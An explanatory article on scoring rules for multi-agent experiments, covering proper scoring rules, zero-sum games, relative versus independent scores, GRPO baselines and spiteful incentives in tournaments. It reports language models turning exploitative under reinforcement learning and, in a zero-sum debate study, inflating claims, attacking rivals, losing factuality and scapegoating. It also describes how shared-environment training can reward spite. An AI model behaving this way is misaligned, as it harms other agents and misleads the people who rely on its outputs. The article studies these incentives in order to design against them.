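# Scoring rules for multi-agent experiments that avoid zero-sum incentives between agents

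## Scoring rules and zero-sum games: the background

Suppose an experimenter asks three agents, which may be people, programs or AI models, for the probability that it will rain tomorrow. They answer 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Once the weather is known, the experimenter has to turn these answers into rewards. Her method determines whether an agent does best by stating the probability it believes, and whether it can gain from another agent's bad answer. Meteorologists and statisticians have studied how to elicit honest answers since about 1950, under the name of scoring rules. Game theorists study conflict between agents, and their best-known term for it is "zero-sum".

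An agent is any participant that receives a score. Its report, r, is what it submits, here the probability of rain. The ground truth, x, is the true answer or the realised outcome, so x = 1 if it rains and x = 0 if it stays dry. A scoring rule is a function S(r, x) that assigns a number to a report and an outcome, where higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, instead treat the score as a penalty, where lower is better, and note that most recent work does the same, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

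An agent that must report today does not know x. What it can work out is its expected score, the average of the two possible scores weighted by its own belief. If it believes that rain has probability p, its expected score for a report r is

E(r) = p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)

### The naive rule and the quadratic rule

The most obvious rule gives each agent the probability that it had put on what actually happened. An agent with a report of 0.7 scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it does not. Reports closer to the truth get higher scores, so the rule looks sound. But take an agent that believes in a 0.7 chance of rain, and work out what it should report:

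E(r) = 0.7·r + 0.3·(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4·r

This increases linearly with r, so the best report is r = 1. An honest report scores 0.58 on average, while a falsely certain one scores 0.70. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a forecasting website, gives a second example and calls the rule "naive". A forecaster knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six, or about 17%. Averaged over the six faces, a report of 17% scores 0.72, while a report of 5% scores 0.80.

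Weather forecasters met this difficulty early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to analyse how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather, and may end up "playing the system". His remedy was to score the squared distance between report and outcome. Written so that higher is better, the quadratic score for a yes-or-no event is

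S(r, x) = 1 − (x − r)²

For the agent with a belief of 0.7, this gives

E(r) = 0.7·[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.3·[1 − r²]

= 0.3 + 1.4·r − r²

= 0.79 − (r − 0.7)²

The squared term in the last line cannot be negative, so the expected score reaches its maximum of 0.79 only at r = 0.7. An agent that moves its report 0.2 in either direction lowers its expected score by 0.04, and one that reports r = 1 lowers it by 0.09. More generally, for any belief p the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², so the best report is p.

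Brier's own formula, still called the Brier score, gives better forecasts lower scores. It adds up the squared errors over all categories, here rain and no rain, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible result. The reward above is 1 minus half the Brier score. Brier illustrated the formula with ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have done best to state a 0.3 chance of rain every time, for a score of 0.42. A forecaster who predicted "no rain" with certainty on all ten days would have scored 0.60, despite being right on seven of them.

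### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the agent's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

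The difference between proper and strictly proper rules affects what an experimenter can learn from a report. The zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery list as proper but not strictly proper, gives 1 if the report is on the correct side of one half and 0 if it is on the wrong side. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 from an honest report, and the same from a report of 0.51 or 1. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but the experimenter learns only which outcome the agent thinks more likely. The quadratic score is strictly proper. The naive rule is not proper at all, and Gneiting and Raftery reject its counterpart for continuous quantities, the linear score, "despite its intuitive appeal".

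The other widely used strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score: the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. An agent scores ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it stays dry. This is the naive rule with a logarithm applied to it, and the logarithm is enough to repair it. With a belief of 0.7 the expected score is 0.7·ln r + 0.3·ln(1 − r). Its slope, 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), is zero only at r = 0.7. The expected scores of an agent with that belief compare as follows:

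| Report r | Naive rule | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | **0.79** | **−0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | **0.70** | 0.70 | −∞ |

The main practical difference between the two proper rules, shown in the last entry of the table, is that the quadratic reward never falls below 0, while the logarithmic score has no lower limit. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who reports 99.9% instead of 99% scores −0.001 instead of −0.01 if the event happens, but −6.9 instead of −4.6 if it does not. An agent that gives probability zero to something that then occurs scores minus infinity, and its average stays there however well it forecasts afterwards.

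There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a theorem in Gneiting and Raftery's review describes them. Write G(p) for the score that an honest agent with belief p expects. For any fixed report r, the expected score is a straight line in p, because p enters only as a weight. If honesty is always best, each such line lies nowhere above the curve G and touches it at p = r. A curve with a supporting line of this kind at every point is convex, which means that it bulges downwards. The theorem also works in reverse. An experimenter can start from any strictly convex curve G (smooth, for simplicity) and obtain a strictly proper rule from it:

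S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

With G(p) = 1 − p + p², these formulas give the quadratic reward. The naive rule also has a convex curve, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², but its lines cross the curve instead of being tangent to it. At p = 0.7, the curve is at 0.58 and the line for the report r = 1 is at 0.70. The difference is the gain from exaggerating in the first calculation.

### What "proper" takes for granted

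All these results assume that the agent wants only to maximize its expected score. An agent that also wants to look confident, or to finish ahead of a colleague, may have good reason to report something other than its belief. Honest reporting scores best on average, but it can lose on a single question. If it rains, for example, an agent that reported 1 scores 1 under the quadratic rule, while an honest agent that reported 0.7 scores 0.91. An experimenter with only a handful of questions may therefore not see the advantage of honest reporting.

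The agent must also be risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at exactly its average payout. This is often false for money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a choice between 999,999 for certain and an even chance of two million or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, but most people offered the choice in money would take the certain sum. Such risk aversion distorts reports even under a strictly proper rule. Suppose the experimenter pays the quadratic score in money, and the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. An agent with a belief of 0.7 then does best to report about 0.65, because a report nearer the middle brings the payments for rain and for dry weather closer together.

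Finally, the agent must have no power over the outcome. A weather forecaster can't make it rain, but an agent that could cause the event it forecasts might report a probability of 1, cause the event and collect the full score.

### Zero-sum, constant-sum and general-sum games

So far we have considered only one agent forecasting the weather. With three agents, the experimenter can make one agent's reward depend on what the others report, and their interests may then conflict. Game theory describes such a situation by listing the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff represents what the player wants to maximise, so money or points can serve as payoffs only if the players want to maximise them.

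A game is zero-sum if the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. The textbook example is Matching Pennies, in which Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a constant-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same number, which need not be zero. If the winner of Matching Pennies receives 1 and the loser receives nothing, the total is always 1:

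| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither player has any reason to play this version differently, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change that player's preferences. Game theorists therefore tend to use "zero-sum" and "constant-sum" interchangeably.

In a general-sum game the total varies from one outcome to another. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the case of two people who share a network. Each can run correct software, which slows down when the line is congested, or defective software, which does not. The payoffs are delays in milliseconds with a minus sign:

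| | Bob: correct | Bob: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Alice: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The totals range from −2 to −6. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better with the defective software whatever the other does, so both end up with a delay of 3 when they could have had a delay of 1. Such a shared loss cannot happen in a two-player constant-sum game, where whatever one player loses the other gains.

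### A constant total and a conflict of interest

People use "zero-sum" to mean either that the payoffs add up to a constant or that one agent gains when another does worse. With exactly two players, the first implies the second, which is probably why people so often confuse them. The implication does not hold with three or more players.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that adding a dummy player, who has no actions to choose from and whose payoff offsets everyone else's, can turn any game into a zero-sum game. For example, two drivers who approach each other on a road without traffic rules might each receive 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not, so their interests coincide completely. If a bystander receives −2 when the drivers succeed and 0 when they fail, the three payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, but the drivers' interests still coincide. Shoham and Leyton-Brown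 conclude that the idea of pure competition makes sense only for exactly two players.

Players can also be opposed when their payoffs don't add up to a constant. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, Abram Demski takes Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 and multiplies Alice's payoffs by 100. The total is now 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but the players' preferences haven't changed, and they still want exactly opposite things. Demski proposes the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no outcome is better than another for one player without being worse for some other player. Conflict can also be partial. In the network game, where the total is not constant, if Bob runs the correct software, Alice's switch from correct to defective software raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 3.

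For an experimenter, whether the agents' interests conflict matters more than whether their scores add up to a constant. Suppose three agents give rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and each receives its own quadratic score. If it rains, they earn 0.99, 0.91 and 0.64, a total of 2.54. If it stays dry, they earn 0.19, 0.51 and 0.84, a total of 1.54. A varying total does not by itself stop agents from wanting each other to do badly, as the network game shows. Here they have no reason to want that, because no agent's report affects another's score. The experimenter could instead give all three a common score, so that each has a stake in the others' accuracy. She could also score each agent against the average of the rest, as Metaculus does with its Peer score, but then the payoffs add up to zero and every agent profits from the others' mistakes.

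## Independent, relative and shared scores

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, forecast the same event, and the experimenter has chosen a strictly proper scoring rule S, such as the quadratic score. She still has to decide whether one agent's reward should depend on how well the other two do. With n agents, whose reports are r₁ to rₙ, agent i could receive any of the following:

Independent score: Iᵢ = S(rᵢ, x)

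Relative score: Rᵢ = S(rᵢ, x) − [1/(n − 1)] · Σ S(rⱼ, x), summing over every agent j except i

Shared score: T = (1/n) · Σ S(rⱼ, x), summing over all n agents

The independent score depends only on the agent's own report and the ground truth. The relative score is the agent's independent score minus the average of the other agents' independent scores. Relative scores always add up to zero, because each agent's S is added once to its own relative score and subtracted in equal parts from those of the other n − 1 agents. The shared score is the average of all the agents' independent scores, so every agent gets the same number. An experimenter who prefers the sum can leave out the factor 1/n.

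### Why subtracting the others' average keeps reports honest

One might expect agents in a zero-sum contest to shade their reports. Under the relative score they have no reason to. If agent i takes expectations over its own belief, its expected relative score is

E[Rᵢ] = E[S(rᵢ, x)] − E[average score of the others]

The agent chooses only rᵢ, and rᵢ does not appear in the last term. When it compares an honest report p with some other report r, that term cancels:

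E[Rᵢ with report p] − E[Rᵢ with report r] = E[S(p, x)] − E[S(r, x)]

The right-hand side is what an agent gains from honesty under the independent score, and it is positive because S is strictly proper. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.7 that reports 0.9 loses the same 0.04 under the relative score as under the quadratic score alone. The agent doesn't need to guess what the others will report. A scoring scheme can therefore be both truthful and zero-sum.

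The proof requires that the other agents' reports do not depend on rᵢ. Suppose A believes the probability is 0.9 and reports first. C, who would otherwise have reported 0.5, then reports the midpoint between 0.5 and A's report. A's report now affects C's score, and A's relative score subtracts part of C's score. With three agents and the quadratic score, A does best to report about 0.84, because the loss from its own error is smaller than the gain from misleading C. Under the independent score, A would still report 0.9. Experimenters who use relative scores should therefore collect all reports before showing any of them.

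The shared score also leaves the best report unchanged, since an agent's own S enters it with the positive weight 1/n. But it weakens the incentive to report truthfully. With three agents, moving a report 0.2 away from the truth lowers the agent's score by about 0.013 instead of 0.04, and with a hundred agents by 0.0004. If thinking carefully takes any effort, an agent in a large group may prefer to leave it to the others. Giving every agent the sum of the scores restores the full 0.04, but if the scores are money, the total payout is n times as large.

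### What an agent gains or loses by helping another

Honest reporting to the experimenter is separate from an agent's attitude to its rivals. Suppose that A, B and C report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the event happens. Under the quadratic rule, their independent scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.75. A's relative score is 0.99 minus the average of 0.91 and 0.75, which is 0.16. Suppose instead that A had passed its evidence to C before the deadline, and C had also reported 0.9. The table gives each figure without and with A's help.

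| Agent | Report | Independent score | Relative score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.04 | 0.883 → 0.963 |
| B | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.04 → −0.08 | 0.883 → 0.963 |
| C | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.75 → 0.99 | −0.20 → 0.04 | 0.883 → 0.963 |

When A helps, its independent score stays the same, its relative score falls by 0.12, and the shared score rises by 0.08. B, which took no part in the exchange, also loses 0.12 under relative scoring. In general, with n agents, if one agent's own score rises by d, every other agent's independent score stays the same, its relative score falls by d/(n − 1), and the shared score rises by d/n.

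These figures assume that the event happened. If it had not, A's evidence would have misled C, and A's relative score would have risen. A's decision depends on the scores it expects beforehand. With a belief of 0.9, A expects the evidence to raise C's score by 0.16, from 0.75 to 0.91, so it expects to lose 0.08 under relative scoring and to gain about 0.05 under shared scoring. Under relative scoring, A therefore has a reason to be honest with the experimenter but also to keep its evidence from C.

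In a larger group, each rival's score has less effect on A's relative score. With eleven agents, C's improvement of 0.24 would lower A's relative score by only 0.024, so A has little reason to withhold help from one particular rival. But if A can lower every other agent's score by d, for instance by spoiling a data source that they all use, A's relative score rises by d however many agents there are.

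Independent scoring makes A indifferent to C's score, so A will not share evidence with C if sharing takes time that A could spend on its own forecast. Independent scoring also does not prevent conflict over scarce resources. If all three agents need the same search tool and only one can use it at a time, A may shut C out to use the tool itself, even though A gains nothing from C's failure.

Training can bring out this behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) examines language models in social dilemmas, which are games like the network example. The models initially tended to cooperate, but reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, made them opportunistic and able to exploit even advanced commercial models. An independent score thus removes one source of conflict, the direct reward for a rival's bad result, but the experimenter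 has to deal with shared resources separately.

### One weight for all three scores

A single formula covers all three arrangements. Give agent i its own score plus a weight w times the average score of the others:

Uᵢ = S(rᵢ, x) + w · (average score of the others)

This is the independent score when w = 0, the relative score when w = −1, and the sum of all the scores when w = n − 1. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of weight altruism and tries to infer from agents' behaviour how much they care about each other. It notes that the game is zero-sum when every agent's weight is −1 and fully cooperative when every weight is n − 1. The earlier proof works for any w because the added term never contains the agent's own report. An experimenter can therefore choose w for its effect on cooperation without weakening the incentive to report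 honestly.

Intermediate weights have a history in machine learning. In 2019 OpenAI published *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), about OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five characters, or heroes, in a video game. Each hero earned its own rewards, for which the designers had a setting called "team spirit". This was a number τ between 0 and 1 that mixed the hero's own reward with the team's average:

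Reward used in training = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

At τ = 0 each hero has an independent reward, and at τ = 1 the team has a shared one. At τ = 0.5 in a team of five, a hero's own reward has weight 0.6 (half directly, plus a fifth of the other half) and each teammate's has weight 0.1. The hero would give up one point of its own only if its teammates gained more than six points in total. The scale doesn't extend to relative scoring within the team, where w would be negative.

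### Baseline and Peer scores at Metaculus

Metaculus calculates an independent score and a relative score for the same forecasts. The logarithmic score underlies both. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed reference that gives every outcome the same probability, so on a yes-or-no question the reference is 50%. A forecast equal to the reference earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. If q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, this comes to

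Baseline score = 100 · (1 + log₂ q)

A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. The Peer score instead takes the natural logarithm of q, subtracts the average logarithm of all the other forecasters on the question, and multiplies the difference by 100. For the reports of A, B and C, when the event happens, the two scores are:

| Agent | Report | Baseline score | Peer score |
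|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 85 | 42 |
| B | 0.7 | 49 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −46 |

If C reports 0.9 as well, A's Baseline score stays at 85 and its Peer score falls from 42 to 13. (Metaculus also has an older score that it calls the "Relative score". That one compares a forecast with the median of the other forecasts, so it need not add up to zero.)

As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +13, which means forecasters did better than chance. The average Peer score is 0 by definition, even if every forecaster improves, so an experimenter who records only relative scores can't see whether her agents are improving as a group.

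Relative scoring can also affect who participates, although it doesn't change what a participant should report. On Metaculus, a forecaster has a score of 0 until they make a forecast. An honest forecaster never expects a negative Baseline score, because they could always submit the reference forecast. But a forecaster who knows that the others are better informed should expect a negative Peer score, and may prefer not to participate.

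The main reason to use a relative score is that questions differ in difficulty. In *New Tournament Scoring*, a post on how Metaculus chose its tournament score, Sylvain gives the example of a question about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone answers 99.9%, so everyone earns about 100 Baseline points and 0 Peer points. A forecaster who has averaged 40 Baseline points and 20 Peer points over thirty questions would have totals of 1,200 and 600. Five such easy questions would raise the Baseline total to 1,700 and leave the Peer total at 600, though answering them took no skill. This is partly why Metaculus chose the Peer score to rank tournament entrants and determine their prizes.

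This argument is strong when agents answer different questions, as they do on a public website, where someone could otherwise improve their rank by picking easy ones. It is much weaker in an experiment where every agent answers every question. The relative score then equals n/(n − 1) times the difference between an agent's own score and the average of all n scores, so it ranks the agents in the same order as their independent scores.

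Even when the questions differ, an experimenter can correct for difficulty without making the agents compete. She can subtract the score of a reference forecaster outside the experiment, such as an older model that answered the same questions beforehand. On the sunrise question, the reference would also say 99.9%, and each agent would again earn 0. Since no agent can influence the reference, none gains from another's mistakes. The correction works well only if the questions that are hard for the agents are also hard for the reference.

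### Competitive scoring rules and self-financed wagering

The relative score has an older origin in paying forecasters. A sponsor can pay each forecaster an independent score in cash, but without a sponsor, the payments to good forecasters have to come from the bad ones. Kilgour and Gerchak solved this problem in 2004 with what they called competitive scoring rules. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, write Kilgour and Gerchak's rule as an agent's own score minus the average of all n scores, including its own. This is the relative score multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so the incentives are the same. Chun and Shachter confirm that the rule is strictly proper for agents who act alone, but not for agents who collude.

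Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, asked whether any other rule would do. They set four conditions for the payments:

- *Budget balance*: the payments add up to zero, whatever happens.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which agent is which.
- *Truthfulness*: an honest report has the highest expected payment, whatever the others report.
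- *Normality*: if an agent changes its report and so raises its own expected payment, nobody else's expected payment rises, and the reverse holds if it lowers its own.

For payments that vary smoothly with the reports, they proved that only the relative score with some strictly proper S meets all four conditions. The proof first uses truthfulness and normality to show that each payment is a function f of the agent's own report, minus a separate deduction for each of the other reports. If a payment contained a term that mixed two agents' reports, one agent's best report would depend on the other's, so honesty would not always be best. By anonymity, the deduction is the same function g for everyone. When all the payments are added together, a report r contributes f(r) − (n − 1) · g(r). Budget balance requires this to be zero, apart from constants, so g = f/(n − 1).

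An independent score satisfies anonymity and truthfulness. It also satisfies normality, because one agent's report has no effect on anyone else's payment. It fails only on budget balance. The conflict between agents therefore comes from requiring them to fund each other's rewards. An experimenter who awards points or a reward signal in training doesn't need this requirement, because she can give them to one agent without taking them from another.

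Lambert and colleagues then let each agent choose how much to stake. The stakes go into a common pot, and agent i, with a stake of mᵢ, receives

Payout = mᵢ · (1 + own score − average score of all agents, weighted by stake)

The scores have to lie between 0 and 1 so that no agent can lose more than its stake. If A, B and C each stake 30 in the running example, they get back 33.20, 30.80 and 26.00, which add up to the original 90. If A first shares its evidence with C, the payouts are 30.80, 28.40 and 30.80, so A gets 2.40 less than it would have without sharing.

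An agent's own score is also part of the average, but this only weakens the incentive to be honest without changing its direction. The mechanism also removes any advantage from splitting a stake among several false identities, which would be useful in an experiment where agents could create copies of themselves. The tradeoff is low stakes, since an agent can never more than double its money, and one that reports anything other than 0 or 1 always recovers part of its stake.

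An agent that trusts its own belief expects at least to break even, because under that belief no other report has a higher expected score. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge the tension with the no-trade theorem, a result in economics under which fully rational agents who start from the same beliefs, and know this about each other, should refuse to bet among themselves. They reply that people do take part in zero-sum markets, because they start from different beliefs or are overconfident.

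Some zero-sum payment rules give agents a reason to misreport. Lambert and colleagues also describe a variant that divides the pot in proportion to stake times score. It allows much larger returns, but an agent's own score also affects the total it is divided by. Suppose A and B stake equal amounts, B reports 0.5, and A believes the probability is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, A expects 50.5% of the pot from an honest report and 50.8% from a report of about 0.62. The distortion shrinks as the number of agents grows, because each agent then has less influence on the total. A small experiment can avoid the distortion by subtracting the others' average score instead of dividing by the total.

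### Subtracting a group average in training

A similar subtraction is now common in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if its reward exceeded some reference value. The difference is the action's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the reference comes from a group of attempts at the same question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for attempt i:

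Advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This saves the developer from training a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with others on the same prompt. The advantages within each group add up to zero. If three attempts earn 0.99, 0.91 and 0.75, they differ from the mean by 0.107, 0.027 and −0.133. These differences are two thirds of the relative scores of A, B and C.

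GRPO does not train models to work against each other if the attempts run independently. If b is the average reward of the other attempts, and vᵢ is the direction in which training would have to adjust the model to make action i more likely, then subtracting b contributes −b · vᵢ to the update. When the attempts are independent, the expected value of b · vᵢ is the product of their expected values. The expected value of vᵢ is zero because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so the model cannot make all of them more likely at once. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, while making them less noisy. Including the attempt's own reward in the mean only rescales the gap between that reward and the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight different questions receive, but it gives no attempt any influence over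 another.

The argument breaks down when the attempts share an environment, because b then depends on what attempt i does. Suppose three agents work on one computer, and each can start a process that lowers its own reward by 0.02 and each of the other two rewards by 0.10. The effect on the agent's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, depends on the reference:

| Reference value | Change in the agent's advantage |
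|---|---|
| Fixed, or an average from separate runs | −0.02 |
| Average of the other two agents | −0.02 + 0.10 = +0.08 |
| Mean of all three agents | −0.02 + 0.22/3 = +0.053 |

When the reference comes from inside the shared environment, training makes the harmful action more likely even though it lowers all three agents' rewards. If all three learn it, each loses 0.22, but their rewards are equal again, so every advantage returns to zero and the training signal doesn't reflect the loss.

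This result comes from the formulas, not from a training run, but *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) supports both halves of it. The paper notes that multi-agent versions of GRPO avoid the problem when they take their reference from independent episodes. It also cites older work in evolutionary theory and economics on how selection by relative payoff, or a tournament between employees, can reward spite.

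The remedy is to run several copies of the shared environment and compare each agent with its counterparts in the other copies. A shared reward requires this in any case, because when all the agents in one copy receive the same reward, subtracting that copy's mean leaves each of them with zero and nothing to learn from.

### Language models in a zero-sum debate

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models behave when a prompt tells them that they are in a zero-sum game. Four leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a task in rounds. In each round, every model saw all the earlier proposals, then wrote a new one at the same time as the others. Under the competitive prompt, completing the task was the first priority, an evaluator would adopt the single winner's proposal, and the loser would receive nothing and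 be removed from the platform. For comparison, the same models also debated without the competitive instructions.

The tasks were difficult search questions with known answers, research proposals on open questions, and short persuasive essays. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on the search questions. For the other tasks, they measured factuality by breaking each text into claims and having a model check them against search results. Another language model rated every text from 0 to 4 for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), incendiary tone, aggressiveness and sycophancy. The average of these four ratings is the over-competition score.

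| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Zero-sum prompt | Zero-sum prompt with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

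The competitive prompt had a large effect on the open-ended tasks and a small one on the search questions. In the essays, puffery rose from 0.50 to 1.80, incendiary tone from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17, while sycophancy fell slightly. The essay debates drifted off topic in 81% of cases instead of 15%, although drift became less common in the research task. Ma and colleagues suggest that a task without a true answer allows more competitive behaviour. That seems plausible, since boasting can sway an evaluator's opinion of an essay but can't change the answer to a search question.

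The last column shows the results when another model, the "fair judge", commented on each proposal after every round, using criteria such as feasibility and novelty. The models competed less, and factuality partly recovered, but accuracy on the search questions halved, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge made the models converge too early and discouraged the speculation that hard searches need. The judge was told to assess how likely an answer was to be accurate and how confident it seemed, and did not score answers against the ground truth. A biased judge, which praised one model whatever it wrote, made the models more sycophantic but less aggressive.

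These results are weaker evidence about relative scores than the phrase "zero-sum" in the prompt suggests. The prompt combined a zero-sum description with a single winner and a threat of removal, and Ma and colleagues did not test these separately. They also did not tell any group that it would receive independent or shared scores. The models may have been responding to the threat or to the need to impress an evaluator, neither of which is part of the relative score as defined above. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the ground truth the same and change only the scoring formula described to the models.

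In another variant, the threat was real within the debate, because after each round the models voted on which proposal was worst and eliminated its author. The proposals became less competitive than under the original prompt, with puffery in the essays down from 1.80 to 1.03, but the competition moved into the voting. Between the first and third rounds of the essay debates, the rating for openly stated ambition to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80, and the rating for scapegoating (voting against a rival to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

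## Rankings, prizes and spiteful incentives

Independent scores prevent conflict only if the agents want the scores themselves. Suppose the experimenter gives A, B and C quadratic scores of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.75, then pays $100 to whoever has the highest. B trails A by 0.08, so it can win by raising its own score or lowering A's by more than that. The scoring rule hasn't changed, but the payments always total $100, so one agent can gain when another does worse.

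Dividing the prize in proportion to score has a similar effect. If the $100 is split this way, A gets $37.36. If A helps C reach a score of 0.99, A's share falls to $34.26, although A's own score hasn't changed. Even a ranking without money can set agents against each other if they or the people who build them care about their place in it.

### The argument about spite

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, examines this problem in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. His main example is a round-robin tournament, in which people submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and every strategy plays every other. In the repeated game, the same two players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. The political scientist Robert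 Axelrod ran two famous tournaments of this kind, which drew attention to "tit for tat", a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Oesterheld thinks the most principled reward would be proportional to the points a strategy earns, such as $100 for 100 points. But this would pay people merely for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers can't hand out in proportion to points. In practice, they usually rank the entrants and reward those at the top.

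Oesterheld then changes the game so that a player can occasionally make its opponent lose 100 points. The player loses nothing by doing this, and the opponent doesn't notice, so it can't retaliate. A player that wants only points has no reason to inflict the loss, but one that wants a high rank always does it, because the loss might push the opponent below it. Suppose X is heading for 300 points and Y for 350. If X inflicts the loss, Y finishes on 250 and X overtakes it. X would still overtake Y if it had to give up a point to do this, so it has reason to accept a small loss of its own.

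If every strategy acts this way, the order stays the same but every total falls. With 40 entrants and one such opportunity per player in each match, each strategy loses 3,900 points. A tournament meant to find good cooperative strategies would then favour those that take every opportunity to harm their opponents.

### Two groups that never compete with their opponents

Oesterheld's remedy is to split the strategies at random into two groups. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group but none in its own. The organiser then ranks the strategies within each group by the points they earned.

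This removes the incentive because no strategy can affect the score of anyone it competes with for a place. X can still take 100 points from an opponent, but that opponent is ranked in the other table, and X never plays the rivals in its own group. The separation depends on the matches being independent. If strategies in Group B could remember X's behaviour and become harsher towards the rest of Group A, X could still harm its rivals indirectly.

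The second-price auction uses the same idea. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who had to pay their own bids would bid less than the item is worth to them to get a lower price, but they have no reason to do this when the winner's bid doesn't set the price. In both cases the designer finds the effect of a decision that creates the bad incentive and removes it, usually with some drawback.

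Splitting the entrants into two groups gives the tournament less information about each strategy. With 40 entrants, a round-robin tests each strategy against 39 opponents, while two equal groups would give each strategy 20 (Oesterheld says 19). If the opponents are a random sample of possible strategies, the split raises the sampling error of a strategy's average score by about 40%. This loss matters most in small tournaments, which are also where entrants are most tempted to be spiteful.

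Outsiders can undo the remedy by publishing their own ranking. If the organiser publishes the strategies, anyone can run a full round-robin. If the organiser publishes only the points, a reader can merge the two tables and call whoever has the highest total the real winner. This comparison is unfair in a small tournament because the two groups faced different opponents, but it becomes fairer as the groups grow. Once a high place in the merged table brings prestige, every point that X takes from an opponent in the other group again improves X's position.

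The organiser could publish less, for example by subtracting the top score in each group from all the scores in that group, so that both winners show 0. But both groups may contain a strategy that always defects, and a careful reader could compare those two strategies' scores to work out the difference between the two scales. Publishing only the order would prevent this, but it would hide whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner. It would also make second place worth less, which encourages risk-taking.

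### When spite matters little

How much spite matters depends on the game and the number of rivals. Oesterheld guesses the incentive for spite is fairly insignificant in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma games of most existing tournaments, because they offer no way to hurt an opponent without giving up much of one's own score. He expects more such opportunities in complex games.

Ranking only two entrants makes the contest fully zero-sum. With more entrants, a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be the one an agent must beat to place higher. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

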